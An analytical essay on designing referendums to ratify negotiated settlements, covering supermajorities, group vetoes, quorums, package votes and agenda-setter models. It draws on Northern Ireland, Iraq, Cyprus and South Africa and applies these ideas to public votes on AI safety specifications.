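The figure fits a population split 60 to 40. If every voter in the smaller group votes Yes, the total reaches 70 per cent only when half of the larger group does too. Trimble's target therefore made sense as a test of unionist opinion. But the threshold protects only the larger group. If every unionist voted Yes, the total would reach 70 per cent with the support of just a quarter of nationalists. In general, when a group makes up a share s of the voters, an overall threshold guarantees that at least half the group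 approves only if it is at least

1 − s/2

That means 80 per cent for a group of 40 per cent, and 95 per cent for a group of 10 per cent.

The same question has come up again in the debate over a future vote on Irish unity, for which the Agreement requires only a simple majority. The Pensive Quill (2021), a blog, reports that the political scientist Michael Gallagher favours a supermajority, so that nationalists could not pass the change alone. It also cites O'Leary's finding that countries with supermajority rules usually set the threshold at 60 or 66 per cent. Neither threshold would give unionists a guarantee if nationalists made up 40 per cent or more of voters.

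The main objection to concurrent majorities is that they let a minority block what most people want. With a 60 to 40 split, just over half of the smaller group, or just over 20 per cent of all voters, can defeat a settlement. Each group's negotiators can also use the threat of a No vote to demand more, as the Schelling conjecture predicts. A veto is fair only if the people it frustrates can tolerate the alternative to a settlement, and in Northern Ireland that alternative was a conflict both communities wanted to end.

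That argument supports requiring separate majorities to found a power-sharing government, which can work only if each side cooperates. It is weaker for a rule that the authorities can enforce without a group's cooperation, although a group that bears most of the burden may still deserve a separate say.

### Iraq's regional veto

The rule for approving Iraq's 2005 constitution protected minorities without asking voters to declare an identity. Under the country's interim law, the draft needed a majority of voters nationwide, and it would fail if two-thirds of voters in any three of the 18 provinces rejected it. Kurdish leaders had wanted this veto clause, and Kurds were a majority in three provinces.

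By the vote on 15 October, the Sunni Arabs had become the group most likely to use the veto. Less than two weeks earlier, the draft's supporters in parliament had tried to make the veto harder to use. Parliament decided that "voters" meant people who cast a ballot when counting the national majority, but everyone on the register when counting the two-thirds needed for a veto. It reversed the decision after the United Nations objected.

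About 79 per cent of voters nationally approved the constitution. About 97 per cent of voters in Anbar and 82 per cent in Salahaddin rejected it, both well over the two-thirds mark. Nineveh, a mixed province, also voted No, but with only about 55 per cent against. Two provinces over that mark were not enough to block the constitution, so it took effect despite overwhelming opposition where Sunni Arabs were most concentrated.

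The regional rule avoided Northern Ireland's counting problem because officials reported each province's result. But provinces only roughly match communities. The clause could protect a group only if it dominated three provinces, and the votes of Sunni Arabs in mixed cities contributed little towards a veto.

Iraq's rule also differs from a requirement that every group approve, because it blocks a settlement only when opposition is both widespread and strong. If a two-thirds test for rejection had applied to Northern Ireland's two communities, the dispute over the unionist vote would not have mattered, because the No share among unionists was well below 67 per cent whether it was 45 or 52.

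### Quorums and boycotts

Neither of the 1998 referendums had a quorum. A quorum is a minimum turnout, or a minimum share of the electorate voting Yes, that is required for a result to count. It is meant to prevent a small, motivated minority from deciding for everyone.

Turnout quorums give opponents a reason to stay at home. If Northern Ireland had required a turnout of 60 per cent, the No side could have defeated the Agreement by not voting, because Yes votes amounted to 57.6 per cent of the electorate. The No side had no chance of winning the count, so by voting its supporters would have lifted turnout above the quorum and allowed the Agreement to pass.

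Macedonia's government agreed with Greece to rename the country North Macedonia, and in 2018 it put the agreement to a referendum with a 50 per cent turnout quorum. Opponents called for a boycott. More than nine in ten of those who voted said Yes, but turnout was about 37 per cent, and nobody could tell how many of the absent voters were opponents and how many had not bothered to vote. The government treated the referendum as advisory, and parliament later approved the change by the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment.

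A quorum of Yes votes, such as the 13 per cent of the electorate that Colombia required in 2016, removes opponents' incentive to stay at home, because abstaining does no more to defeat the deal than voting No. But if the quorum is high, indifferent people who don't vote in effect vote against the deal. The Republic of Ireland's 94.4 per cent Yes vote would only just have cleared a requirement that half of the electorate vote Yes.

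Boycotts can do damage even when a referendum has no quorum, as the 1973 poll showed. Under concurrent majorities, a boycott by nearly everyone in a group also lets the few who vote decide for the whole group. A separate majority for a group therefore needs a minimum number of votes from that group. It is safer to require that a minimum share of the group's eligible voters vote Yes than to require a minimum turnout.

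### Voters or legislators

A referendum and a vote by elected representatives can produce different results in the same community. Six of the ten Ulster Unionist members of the British Parliament opposed the Agreement, while unionist voters probably supported it by a small margin. Ratification would have failed if it had depended on those ten. The referendum also reached people whom legislators heard from less often. ARK estimates that about 147,000 people who did not usually vote did so in May.

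Separate approval by each group is easier to check in a legislature than in a referendum. Legislators vote in the open and belong to parties, so anyone can see whether a majority of each side voted Yes. Members of the new assembly declared themselves unionist, nationalist or other, so parallel consent could work there, though it could not in a secret ballot.

Legislators also have more time and more help than voters. Parliament in London took from 15 July to 19 November 1998 to turn the Agreement into law, according to *Ratification Mechanism*, part of the Peace Accords Matrix's record of how the parties carried out the Agreement. Voters had six weeks between the signing and the referendum, and had to fit their reading around their jobs. On the same day, voters in the Republic also decided on the EU's Amsterdam Treaty. Sinnott reported that a third of those who voted against the treaty said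 they did so because they did not know enough about it. Voters in that position cannot ask for more time, whereas a legislative committee can call witnesses.

Legislators can amend the law that puts a settlement into effect, but not the settlement itself. They can still tell the negotiators which clause has to change, whereas a referendum shows only how many people voted each way.

A settlement can be ratified by both legislators and voters. In the Republic, parliament passed the amendment bill before voters approved it, and in the United Kingdom legislation followed the vote. Qvortrup, in *Two Cheers for the 1998 GFA Referendum*, thinks politicians should deliberate and the people should have the final say. In research on earlier referendums, he also found that they led to peace when all the major parties had reached agreement beforehand. His evidence is about when to hold a referendum,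 and does not show that voters judge a settlement better than their representatives do.

### One majority or several for an AI rule

The groups that an AI rule affects can differ in size far more than unionists and nationalists did. With the DNA-screening specification, for example, everyone bears the risk of a pathogen, but a very strict bound would mainly burden the researchers who order the sequences. If they are 1 per cent of voters, they have almost no influence on a single count. The overall threshold would have to be 99.5 per cent to guarantee the support of half of them, so a supermajority cannot replace a separate vote for a group that small.

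Separate votes narrow what the negotiators can agree to, because the deal has to be in every group's win-set. In the example of the developer and the safety group, suppose the general public will approve any strictness of at least 0.2. If researchers will approve anything up to 0.25, a deal between 0.2 and 0.25 is still possible, but if they will approve only up to 0.15, no specification can pass.

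The risk of rejection grows with the number of groups that must approve. If five groups each have an 80 per cent chance of approving, and their votes are independent, the chance that all five approve is 33 per cent. Votes are usually somewhat correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but adding a group never makes approval more likely.

A sensible default for an AI rule is one overall majority, with a separate count only for groups that would bear a burden most voters escape. A veto modelled on Iraq's, under which two-thirds of a group must reject a specification to block it, suits those groups better than a requirement of majority approval. It would let researchers block a bound that two-thirds of them considered ruinous, but not let a bare majority block one because they mildly preferred something looser. A group too small or too scattered to organise might do better with a seat in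 the bargaining.

Whoever runs the vote would have to decide who belongs to each group before the bargaining begins, using evidence people can check, such as a record of past orders for DNA. If membership stayed open, a developer could enrol friendly customers as researchers, and after a close result each side could choose the definition that gave it a majority.

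## Voting on the whole deal, and what applies if it fails

People who ratify a settlement usually do so in a package vote, where they say yes or no to the whole text and cannot amend it. An amendment would need every party's agreement, and it could undo a trade, because a party may have accepted one clause in exchange for another.

### Why trades need a single vote

Suppose voters form three equal blocs and a settlement has three clauses. Each clause is worth +3 to one bloc and −1 to each of the others. Without a settlement, everyone gets 0.

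| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | fails, 2 blocs to 1 |
| Clause 2 alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | fails, 2 blocs to 1 |
| Clause 3 alone | −1 | −1 | +3 | fails, 2 blocs to 1 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 | passes unanimously |

Separate votes would leave every bloc with nothing, although the whole package makes all of them better off. Allowing amendments would also undo the deal. A and B would first vote to drop clause 3 from the full package, because each would then get +2 instead of +1. That would leave C with −2, so C would join A to drop clause 2, raising A to +3 and C to −1. B and C would then drop clause 1. Each amendment would win by two blocs to one, and every bloc would end up back at 0.

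The Good Friday Agreement contained a trade of this kind. Unionists valued the guarantee about staying in the United Kingdom, and nationalists valued the new council where ministers from Northern Ireland and the Irish government would meet. If people had voted on each part separately, the unionist majority could have kept the guarantee and rejected the council.

### Packages with unpopular clauses

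A package vote can also pass clauses that most voters dislike. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, give an example with five voters and three clauses that matter equally to everyone. One voter likes all three clauses, one likes the first and second, one likes the first and third, one likes only the first, and one likes none. If people vote for any package in which they like more clauses than they dislike, this one passes three to two, even though three of the five voters dislike the second clause and three dislike the third. The group would have done better with the first clause alone.

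Negotiators who know what voters think can therefore attach unpopular clauses to popular ones. To find out how far this could go, Jones and colleagues used Americans' answers to a 2020 election survey on 11 political issues. They drew 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and searched for the packages of issues that would most often defeat each committee's majority view. In every committee, some grouping defeated the majority on most of the issues, usually seven or eight and at most ten.

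These are worst cases. Whoever chose the packages had to know how every member would vote, and the committees excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the issues, about nine in ten respondents. Packages that Jones and colleagues assembled at random did slightly more good than harm on average. Negotiators who put a single package to a vote have fewer ways to manipulate the result than someone who can arrange several.

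Even a large Yes vote is weak evidence that voters like any particular clause. In another of Jones and colleagues' examples, seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine clauses because each of them likes four and dislikes five. Their likes are spread so that seven of the clauses each have majority support. If the likes and dislikes were swapped, the voters would unanimously approve the package even though a majority opposed each of those seven clauses.

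Negotiators might try to avoid this by giving the majority what it wants on each point, but voters can still reject the resulting package. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) illustrate the problem in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. Suppose the issues are three settings in a specification, each either strict or loose. Two voters want all three strict, and the other three each want only one strict, a different one in each case. Every setting then has a three-to-two majority for strict. But if people vote for a specification only when they agree with most of its settings, the all-strict version loses by three votes to two.

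Loosening any one of the settings turns that defeat into a four-to-one victory. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, prove that if all the issues matter equally to everyone, there is always a compromise package that follows the majority on more than half the issues and receives at least as many Yes votes as No votes. The guarantee can fail when voters disagree about which issues matter most, as they usually do. Baharav and colleagues show that two different sets of priorities are enough to break it. They also show that the all-majority package can't lose if the majorities on the separate issues, weighted by voters' priorities, average at least three-quarters.

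### Clauses that depend on each other

Separate votes would expose the unpopular clauses, but they work well only when voters' preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's view of one clause does not depend on what happens to the others. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give the example of one proposition to lengthen prison sentences and another to build more prisons. A voter who wants both may oppose longer sentences if no prisons are built, because the existing ones would be overcrowded. If she votes on both at once, she has to guess whether the prisons will pass before she can decide about the sentences. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that she should base this guess on the cases in which her own vote decides the question.

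When voters' preferences on one clause depend on what happens to the others, clause-by-clause voting can produce the outcome that every voter ranks last. Suppose three equal blocs vote on three bond issues. Each bloc wants a different two of them and ranks passing all three last, because it thinks that much borrowing would be ruinous. Each bond issue gets the votes of two blocs, so all three pass.

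Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A problem with referendums*, compare several remedies. If people vote on one proposal at a time and learn each result before the next vote, they no longer have to guess. In the bond example, once the first two issues have passed, all three blocs will vote against the third. Trading votes also prevents outcomes that everyone likes least. Lacy and Niou note that both remedies are easier in legislatures than in referendums, because legislators vote repeatedly and can make deals with each other. Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, suggest letting ordinary voters revise their votes over several rounds. For a national referendum, this would mean holding the vote several times.

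Brams and colleagues looked for the problem in nearly 1.7 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, using three environmental propositions on forest purchases, water projects and parks. About 26 per cent of voters supported all three, and 25 per cent opposed all three. In the county's count the forest and park measures won and the water measure lost, a combination that only 5.9 per cent of voters had chosen. Brams and colleagues considered this a dubious compromise.

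The figure is weaker evidence against separate votes than it looks, because the ballots record votes, not rankings. Someone who voted for all three measures may have been quite happy to get two. Even if no voter's preference on one measure had depended on the outcome of the others, few people might have voted for the exact combination that won. The ballots show that separate votes can produce a combination few people voted for, but not that voters disliked it.

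Voters could instead choose among all the possible combinations of clauses. Brams and colleagues recommend this for two or three related propositions, which have four or eight combinations, but ten clauses would have 1,024. Lang and Xia (2009) note that the number of combinations is the main practical difficulty with such votes. A negotiated settlement adds another problem, because the parties have agreed to only one combination. A clause is better suited to a separate question if no party traded anything for it and it would make sense without the rest of the deal.

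### The setter model

In a package vote, voters compare the settlement with the fallback rule, the rule that applies if the vote fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this comparison in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect, which the official doesn't control. The official, whom they call the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows the voters' preferences. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback, so a worse fallback lets the official spend more.

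Suppose a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and building the new one means demolishing the old one. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one that every voter thinks is too expensive, because they can't vote for a cheaper one.

The same reasoning applies to the strictness of an AI specification. Suppose the developer and the safety group act as a single proposer who wants strictness x = 0.3. Suppose the median voter wants 0.6, so half the voters want a rule at least that strict and half want one no stricter. Assume each voter chooses between the proposal and the fallback by picking the one closer to their ideal, and votes Yes if the two are equally close. The median voter's choice then decides the result.

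With a fallback of 0.2, voters will accept anything from 0.2 to 1, because those outcomes are at least as close to the median voter's ideal of 0.6 as the fallback is. The proposer's 0.3 therefore passes. With a fallback of 0.5, voters will accept only 0.5 to 0.7, so the proposer can do no better than the fallback itself.

| Fallback rule | What voters accept | Proposer's best result |
|---|---|---|
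| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | only 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 |

A stricter fallback does not always lead to a stricter rule. Raising the fallback from 0.2 to 0.6 makes the result stricter, but raising it to 0.9 loosens the result to 0.3. Voters who find the fallback far too strict are as easy to exploit as voters who find it far too loose. If anyone could put forward a rival proposal, 0.6 would beat every alternative, whatever the fallback.

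The proposer may not know exactly what voters want. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) describes the resulting choice between a proposal that is sure to pass and one that will pass only if voters turn out to be favourable. For instance, with a fallback of 0.8, a median voter at 0.6 accepts nothing looser than 0.4, but one at 0.55 would accept 0.3. A proposer with a target of 0.3 can propose 0.4 and miss by 0.1, or propose 0.3 and miss by 0.5 if voters refuse. If it cares only about the average distance from its target, the gamble is worthwhile when the chance of the more favourable voter is above 80 per cent, so a proposer can lose a vote without having made a mistake.

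Further votes can give the proposer more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can make one proposal after another, each against whatever the previous vote left in place. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters foresee what she will do. This holds when policy has enough dimensions to offer different majorities different things, as the amendments in the three-bloc example did. It does not hold for a single scale of strictness, because once 0.5 is in force, no majority would move to 0.3.

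### Bargainers who prefer the fallback

Treating the bargainers as a single proposer hides the fact that one of them may want the vote to fail. The developer's payoff was 1 − x and the safety group's was x. If the deal is 0.3 and the fallback is 0.2, the developer gets 0.7 if voters approve the deal and 0.8 if they reject it. If the fallback is 0.5 instead, rejection raises the safety group's payoff from 0.3 to 0.5. When two parties want opposite things on a single scale, any fallback on that scale that differs from the deal gives one of them a reason to want a No vote.

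A party in this position would not sign if a breakdown in the talks led to the same fallback as a failed vote. But the two may have different consequences. For example, a developer might fear that a breakdown would bring hostile legislation, while a failed vote would leave a weak voluntary code in place. It could then sign the deal, get credit for compromising, and do little to help it pass.

Both bargainers will want the vote to succeed if the fallback is bad for both, as in the original example, where the developer got 0.4 and the safety group 0. Voters may well dislike such a fallback too, and then they will accept almost any deal to avoid it. A fallback that keeps the bargainers committed to their deal can therefore weaken the voters' control over it, which makes it hard to choose a fallback for an AI system.

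### Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model on school budgets in Oregon. The state let each school district spend up to a legal limit without asking voters, and a district that wanted more had to win an annual vote. The limit started from a base figure related to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year, reaching about 37 times the base by 1978. Many districts had a low base or none, and their voters risked having no local school budget if they voted No.

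This made Oregon a promising natural experiment, because current school boards had no control over a limit that went back to 1916. If the setter model is right, districts with a low base should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high base. If school boards propose what the median voter wants, the base should make no difference. Districts that spent heavily in 1916 may differ in wealth or population, so a fair test has to account for those differences.

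Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published, so their 1978 paper offers an untested prediction. The prediction also rests on strong assumptions, including a setter with no competitors, full turnout, one vote and complete knowledge of what voters want. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The numbers above are therefore best read as showing which way a fallback pushes the result.

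Romer and Rosenthal also drew a lesson for Congress, which was then considering a requirement that federal programmes justify their whole budgets every five years or lose them. Supporters hoped this would cut spending, but Romer and Rosenthal thought it could strengthen agencies whose work Congress would never allow to stop, since legislators would have to choose between the agency's proposal and nothing.

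### Can voters judge a long text?

This assumes that voters know what they are voting on. Colombia's 2016 agreement ran to 297 pages, and a formal specification for an AI system could be long and unreadable to anyone without training in logic. Most voters won't study such a text, but they may be able to judge it from simpler evidence, such as who supports it.

The classic study, *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994), surveyed California voters who faced five complicated insurance reform measures on the same ballot. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported tended to vote much as well-informed voters did. This suggests that a voter who knows what the industry wants, and whether her own interests conflict with it, can manage without reading the text. One weakness is that the survey's scale of political knowledge gave higher scores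 to people who left questions unanswered, which blurs the line between informed and uninformed voters.

Lupia (1992) earlier modelled voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. Such voters can learn from credible endorsements and from what the proposer spends to get a measure onto the ballot. Someone who spends millions to change a rule probably expects the change to be large, and a voter who is fairly content with the current rule can take that as a warning.

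But voters may not use these cues as much as the theory requires. In *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom*, Burnett and McCubbins studied three ballot measures and concluded that voters made only limited use of endorsements. An endorsement can help only voters who have heard of it and know what the endorser stands for.

Negotiated settlements make endorsements harder to interpret. If an industry supports a measure and a consumer group opposes it, voters can follow the side they trust. When OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California proposals, voters who trusted either one had the same reason to vote Yes, and neither organisation still had a reason to criticise what the joint text left out. Their agreement is good evidence that the text serves both of them, but weaker evidence about its disadvantages for other people. The opinion of an informed group outside the talks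 would be more useful for judging those.

Voters also need to know the fallback. Suppose they want 0.6 and the true fallback is 0.5, but the proposer convinces them that it is 0.2. They will then approve a deal at 0.3, even though voting No would have given them a rule closer to the one they want. Most cues concern the deal, and the proposer has an incentive to exaggerate how bad the fallback is. A neutral description of the fallback on the ballot paper, next to a summary of the deal, would help prevent this.

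### Votes without amendments in legislatures

Legislators can normally amend what comes before them, which is useful for ordinary laws but a problem for a deal that outsiders have signed. Congress had already refused to carry out part of the Kennedy Round of trade talks, so other governments had reason to doubt that an American negotiator's concessions would survive.

In 1974 Congress adopted a procedure for approving trade agreements, then known as fast track and now as trade promotion authority. Congress passes a law in advance that sets objectives for trade negotiations and requires the president to consult legislators and give notice before signing an agreement. In return, each chamber commits to vote within a fixed period on the bill that puts the agreement into effect. Members cannot amend the bill, and it needs only a simple majority to pass.

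The ban on amendments works like the package vote in the three-bloc example. Without it, Congress could keep the other country's concessions and strike out the American ones, and a foreign government that expected this would hold back its best offer. The ban also makes the president something like Romer and Rosenthal's setter, since members can choose only between his agreement and whatever trade rules already apply. The objectives and consultations are meant to offset this power by giving Congress influence before the text is final.

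In practice, legislators can still reopen a deal. In 2019 Democrats in the House of Representatives delayed the vote on the agreement replacing NAFTA, the North American trade pact, until the three governments had signed changes on labour standards, medicines and enforcement. Congress then passed the bill without amendments. Each chamber can also change its own rules. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for a trade agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011.

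Governments in parliamentary systems have a stronger tool, because they can make the fallback worse. In 1995 members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to the prime minister's budget. He made the budget vote a vote of confidence, so rejecting the budget would bring down the government. The legislature passed it unamended.

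## How the talks and the campaign affect the vote: Cyprus in 2004

On 24 April 2004 Greek and Turkish Cypriots voted separately on the same peace plan. Turkish Cypriots approved it by nearly two to one, but Greek Cypriots rejected it by about three to one, so it never took effect. The plan gave the two communities different things, which explains some of the gap. They also faced different consequences if it failed, and their leaders had behaved very differently during the talks and the campaign.

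### A plan that nobody signed

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup organised by Greece's military government. Greek Cypriots run the internationally recognised republic in the south, and only Turkey recognises the Turkish Cypriot state in the north. The Annan Plan, named after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, would have joined the two in a loose federation. Turkish Cypriots would have handed back territory in return for a share of power and membership of the European Union.

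Cyprus was due to join the EU on 1 May 2004, and the UN wanted both communities to vote before then. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2004) describes the procedure both sides accepted on 13 February. They would negotiate in Cyprus until 22 March and then, if necessary, meet with Greece and Turkey to try to agree by 29 March. If they were still deadlocked, Secretary-General Kofi Annan would complete the text himself. He had originally offered only to fill in blanks in the text, but the Turkish Cypriot leader, Rauf Denktash, proposed the wider power. This meant the plan could not go to a vote unchanged, and neither side would accept a vote on it in that form.

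The talks gave Annan little guidance. The Greek Cypriot side, led by President Tassos Papadopoulos, did not produce its complete list of demands until 25 March. The list was 44 pages long and did not rank the demands by importance. The Turkish Cypriots had handed over a list of priorities a week earlier. At the final round in Switzerland, the two delegations never held a formal meeting. Annan completed the text, which nobody signed, shortly before midnight on 31 March, 24 days before the vote.

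An arbitrator can trade one concern against another only if he knows which matters more to each side. Annan thought he might have met more of the Greek Cypriots' demands if they had ranked them. The missing signatures also mattered, because Papadopoulos had agreed only to hold a vote and had never endorsed the text. The plan's authority therefore depended entirely on the voters. A safety specification that a formula computes from stakeholders' preferences would be in a similar position unless the stakeholders endorsed the result.

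Both sides could object to parts of the final text. It would have roughly doubled the amount of property in the north that Greek Cypriots could reclaim and cut the number of Greek and Turkish troops allowed on the island. But it would also have let 650 Turkish soldiers stay even after Turkey joined the EU, and kept the 1960 treaty under which Turkey claims a right to intervene. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question* describes the plan as one-sided and harmful to Greek Cypriots' rights. Annan rejected that charge, though he was defending his own text.

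### Why a No was cheap for Greek Cypriots

The United Nations report gives the result as 24.2 per cent Yes among Greek Cypriots and 64.9 per cent Yes among Turkish Cypriots. The summary of Amaral's thesis puts the Greek Cypriot figure at 23 per cent, but the thesis uses the UN's number. The plan would have failed even without the requirement for separate majorities. At these rates, it would have passed on a single count only if Turkish Cypriots, much the smaller community, had cast 63 per cent of all the votes. The Cypriot government objects that settlers from Turkey voted in the north, but their votes could not have caused the rejection in the south.

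By the end of 2002 the EU had in effect decided that Cyprus would join with or without a deal. If the plan failed, Greek Cypriots would still join a week after the vote, but Turkish Cypriots would miss most of the benefits of membership.

Suppose a voter in either community thinks the plan itself would leave her 2 points worse off but values EU membership at 5 points. If membership depends on the plan, she gains 3 points by approving it, so she votes Yes. If membership is coming anyway, she loses 2 points by approving it, so she votes No. The EU had removed the main reason for a doubtful Greek Cypriot to accept the plan but kept it for a doubtful Turkish Cypriot.

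Annan wrote that the prospect of EU membership had once given both sides an incentive to compromise. By the time Turkey and the Turkish Cypriot leadership were ready to act on it, the Greek Cypriots' incentive had weakened. Papadopoulos made a similar argument for rejection in a broadcast on 7 April, calling for a "resounding No" and asking voters why they should give up their recognised state just as membership was about to strengthen it.

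Accession was one of several reasons for the No vote. Annan also mentioned distrust of Turkey, the short time available, a weak Yes campaign and the belief that another chance would come along soon. That belief has the same effect as the ratifier's patience in Humphreys' model. The belief was mistaken, because no later round of talks has produced a settlement.

Polls suggest that opinion shifted before the vote. *Negotiated settlements and peace referendums* (Loizides 2014) cites a February 2003 poll in which half of each community opposed the plan. By the vote, opposition had risen by about 26 points among Greek Cypriots and fallen by about 15 among Turkish Cypriots. The paper also cites 54 per cent support among Greek Cypriots a year before the February 2003 poll, but if that date is right, the earlier poll cannot have asked about the plan itself, because the UN presented the first version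 in November 2002.

### Amaral's comparison with Northern Ireland

Amaral asked whether the way negotiators run talks affects the referendum that follows. She compared the Annan Plan with the Good Friday Agreement, using interviews with politicians and civil society figures in both places in 2014. She looked at the mediators' strategy, which parties took part, whether civil society groups did too, and the design of the agreement. She traced how these affected the parties' support for the deal, the strength of the campaigns and voters' uncertainty.

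The mediators' strategies differed most in who had to agree. In Northern Ireland the parties had to reach sufficient consensus themselves, so the main ones were committed to the deal before the campaign began. In Cyprus the mediator could finalize the text without the parties' agreement. Greek Cypriot parties had to take a position on a week-old text that their president had already condemned. AKEL, the largest of them, had long supported reunification, but it asked for a postponement and then recommended what it called a soft No. The Yes campaign had waited for the final text and became active only in the last ten days.

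Including more parties in the talks gave the deal more advocates. The Turkish Cypriot delegation had included Mehmet Ali Talat as well as Denktash. When Denktash refused to go to Switzerland and then opposed the plan, Talat negotiated it and campaigned for it. The Greek Cypriot delegation had no equivalent of Talat. Two former Greek Cypriot presidents and the leader of the second-largest party did support the plan, but they had to argue against Papadopoulos, who had negotiated on their behalf.

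Civil society groups made a similar difference. Turkish Cypriot business groups, unions and activists had held rallies for years before the vote to push their leaders towards a settlement, and they used the same network to run a joint Yes campaign. According to Haider's (2016) research review, *Communicating peace agreements*, the Greek Cypriot Yes campaign had no coherent leadership or effective advertising.

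The two agreements looked very different to voters. The Good Friday Agreement was a short document that left policing reform to a commission and was vague about when paramilitary groups would give up their weapons. The Annan Plan was meant to settle everything in advance. Its technical committees completed 131 laws and cooperation agreements, totaling almost 9,000 pages. The UN had expected to finish about 44 laws before the vote, but the Greek Cypriot side wanted far more so that the new state would work from its first day.

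The plan's detail was meant to reassure voters, but it also gave opponents more to attack. Loizides points out that voters could not send the plan back to have a disputed point clarified. A vague plan, though, lets each side describe a different deal to its supporters, and the argument starts again when someone has to carry the deal out.

Amaral found that support was higher in the communities where the talks had included more parties and had involved civil society, directly or informally. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on four communities in two conflicts. Who takes part also depends partly on existing attitudes. Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party walked out of the Northern Ireland talks when Sinn Féin joined, then campaigned for a No vote. Parties that expect to dislike a deal tend to stay out of the talks, so some of the link between taking part and voting Yes would exist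 even if taking part changed nobody's mind. The communities also had different fallbacks if the deal failed, which is another serious explanation for the difference in support.

### The Yes campaign in Northern Ireland

*Coping with Spoilers in Northern Ireland* describes how supporters of the Good Friday Agreement won over doubtful voters. Quintin Oliver, who had run an umbrella body for voluntary organisations, led a Yes campaign that was formally independent of the parties. His professional advisers told him to focus on doubters and avoid defending individual clauses, because arguments about details such as power-sharing would confuse voters more than persuade them.

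The campaign therefore presented the vote as a choice between two futures. Its posters used road signs, one pointing ahead and one marking a dead end. Oliver's team and its allies held meetings and debates with students, workers, clergy, former prisoners and victims' families. The unionist News Letter and the nationalist Irish News published a joint editorial in favour. David Trimble and the nationalist leader John Hume shook hands at a U2 concert. John Major, the former Conservative prime minister, appeared in order to answer the claim that the Agreement would end Northern Ireland's British identity.

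The authorities released several IRA prisoners to help win over sceptical republicans, but the celebrations that greeted them alarmed Protestants. Support for the Agreement rose in the polls after the handshake, especially among the young, but nobody has been able to separate the effect of any one event from that of the rest of the campaign.

Haider attributes part of the success to the warning that a No vote would bring back violence. Psychologists have found that people generally try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, so a campaign can do better by describing what voters would lose. But voters have to believe in the loss, and those in Northern Ireland had lived through the violence. Almost no one had died in the Cyprus conflict since 1974, so a warning about the status quo would have meant little to Greek Cypriots in the peaceful, prosperous south.

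A campaign like Oliver's gives voters a fairly clear idea of what happens if they reject the deal, but only a vague idea of the deal itself. It can win consent to the settlement as a whole, but its victory is poor evidence that voters understood particular clauses. That evidence is particularly weak here because Trimble and Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, each assured doubters on his own side that they were giving up nothing.

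### Secret talks and informed voters

Negotiators make concessions more easily in private. A party can offer something on condition that it gets something back, and if the trade falls through, its supporters never learn of the offer. Voters need to understand these concessions well enough to judge them, and a few weeks may not be enough.

The Cyprus talks were neither private nor informative to the public. Denktash briefed the press every day, and hostile accounts of private meetings with the Greek Cypriot leader often appeared in the newspapers. The United Nations found that these disclosures discouraged frank discussion. They also led the public to see each offer as a defeat.

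The UN put the plan on its website in Greek and Turkish in early 2003, more than a year before the vote, so lack of access to the text was not the main problem. But few people read such a document without help, and explaining it proved difficult. Before the final round, no Greek Cypriot television station would make a joint phone-in programme with a Turkish Cypriot one. After it, state television refused airtime to the UN envoy who had run the talks.

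A promised referendum can make this worse. Haider reports a danger, which Loizides has called moral hazard, that leaders will skip consultation during the talks because the people will vote at the end. Voters may then be hearing about the hard compromises for the first time.

Negotiators could keep offers secret while publishing the list of issues, the main options for each and the likely consequences. Haider describes a questionnaire of this kind that researchers used in the Netherlands around the 2005 referendum on the EU's constitution. It gave experts' estimates of each option's consequences and asked people to rate each consequence before choosing. People made more consistent choices, particularly those who knew least about politics, and a large share changed how they intended to vote.

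Publishing each chapter of a deal as soon as the parties agree on it would give voters more information, but it is riskier. If one side gives way on territory in return for a later concession on security, its supporters would see the loss before the gain. It is better to publish linked chapters like these together.

### South Africa's vote before the deal

South Africa's government asked its voters much earlier. In February 1992 the governing National Party lost a by-election in Potchefstroom, and its opponents said President F. W. de Klerk no longer spoke for the white minority in the talks on ending apartheid. He called a referendum for March, asking white voters whether they supported continuing the reform process, which aimed at a new constitution through negotiation. He promised to resign if he lost. His party's officials expected 55 per cent at best, but 68.7 per cent voted Yes.

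Loizides calls this a mandate referendum because it gives a leader authority to negotiate before a settlement exists. It is not ratification under the definitions used here, since voters had no finished text to approve. De Klerk said he would not return to white voters unless the final settlement differed substantially from what his party had in mind, and he never held a second referendum.

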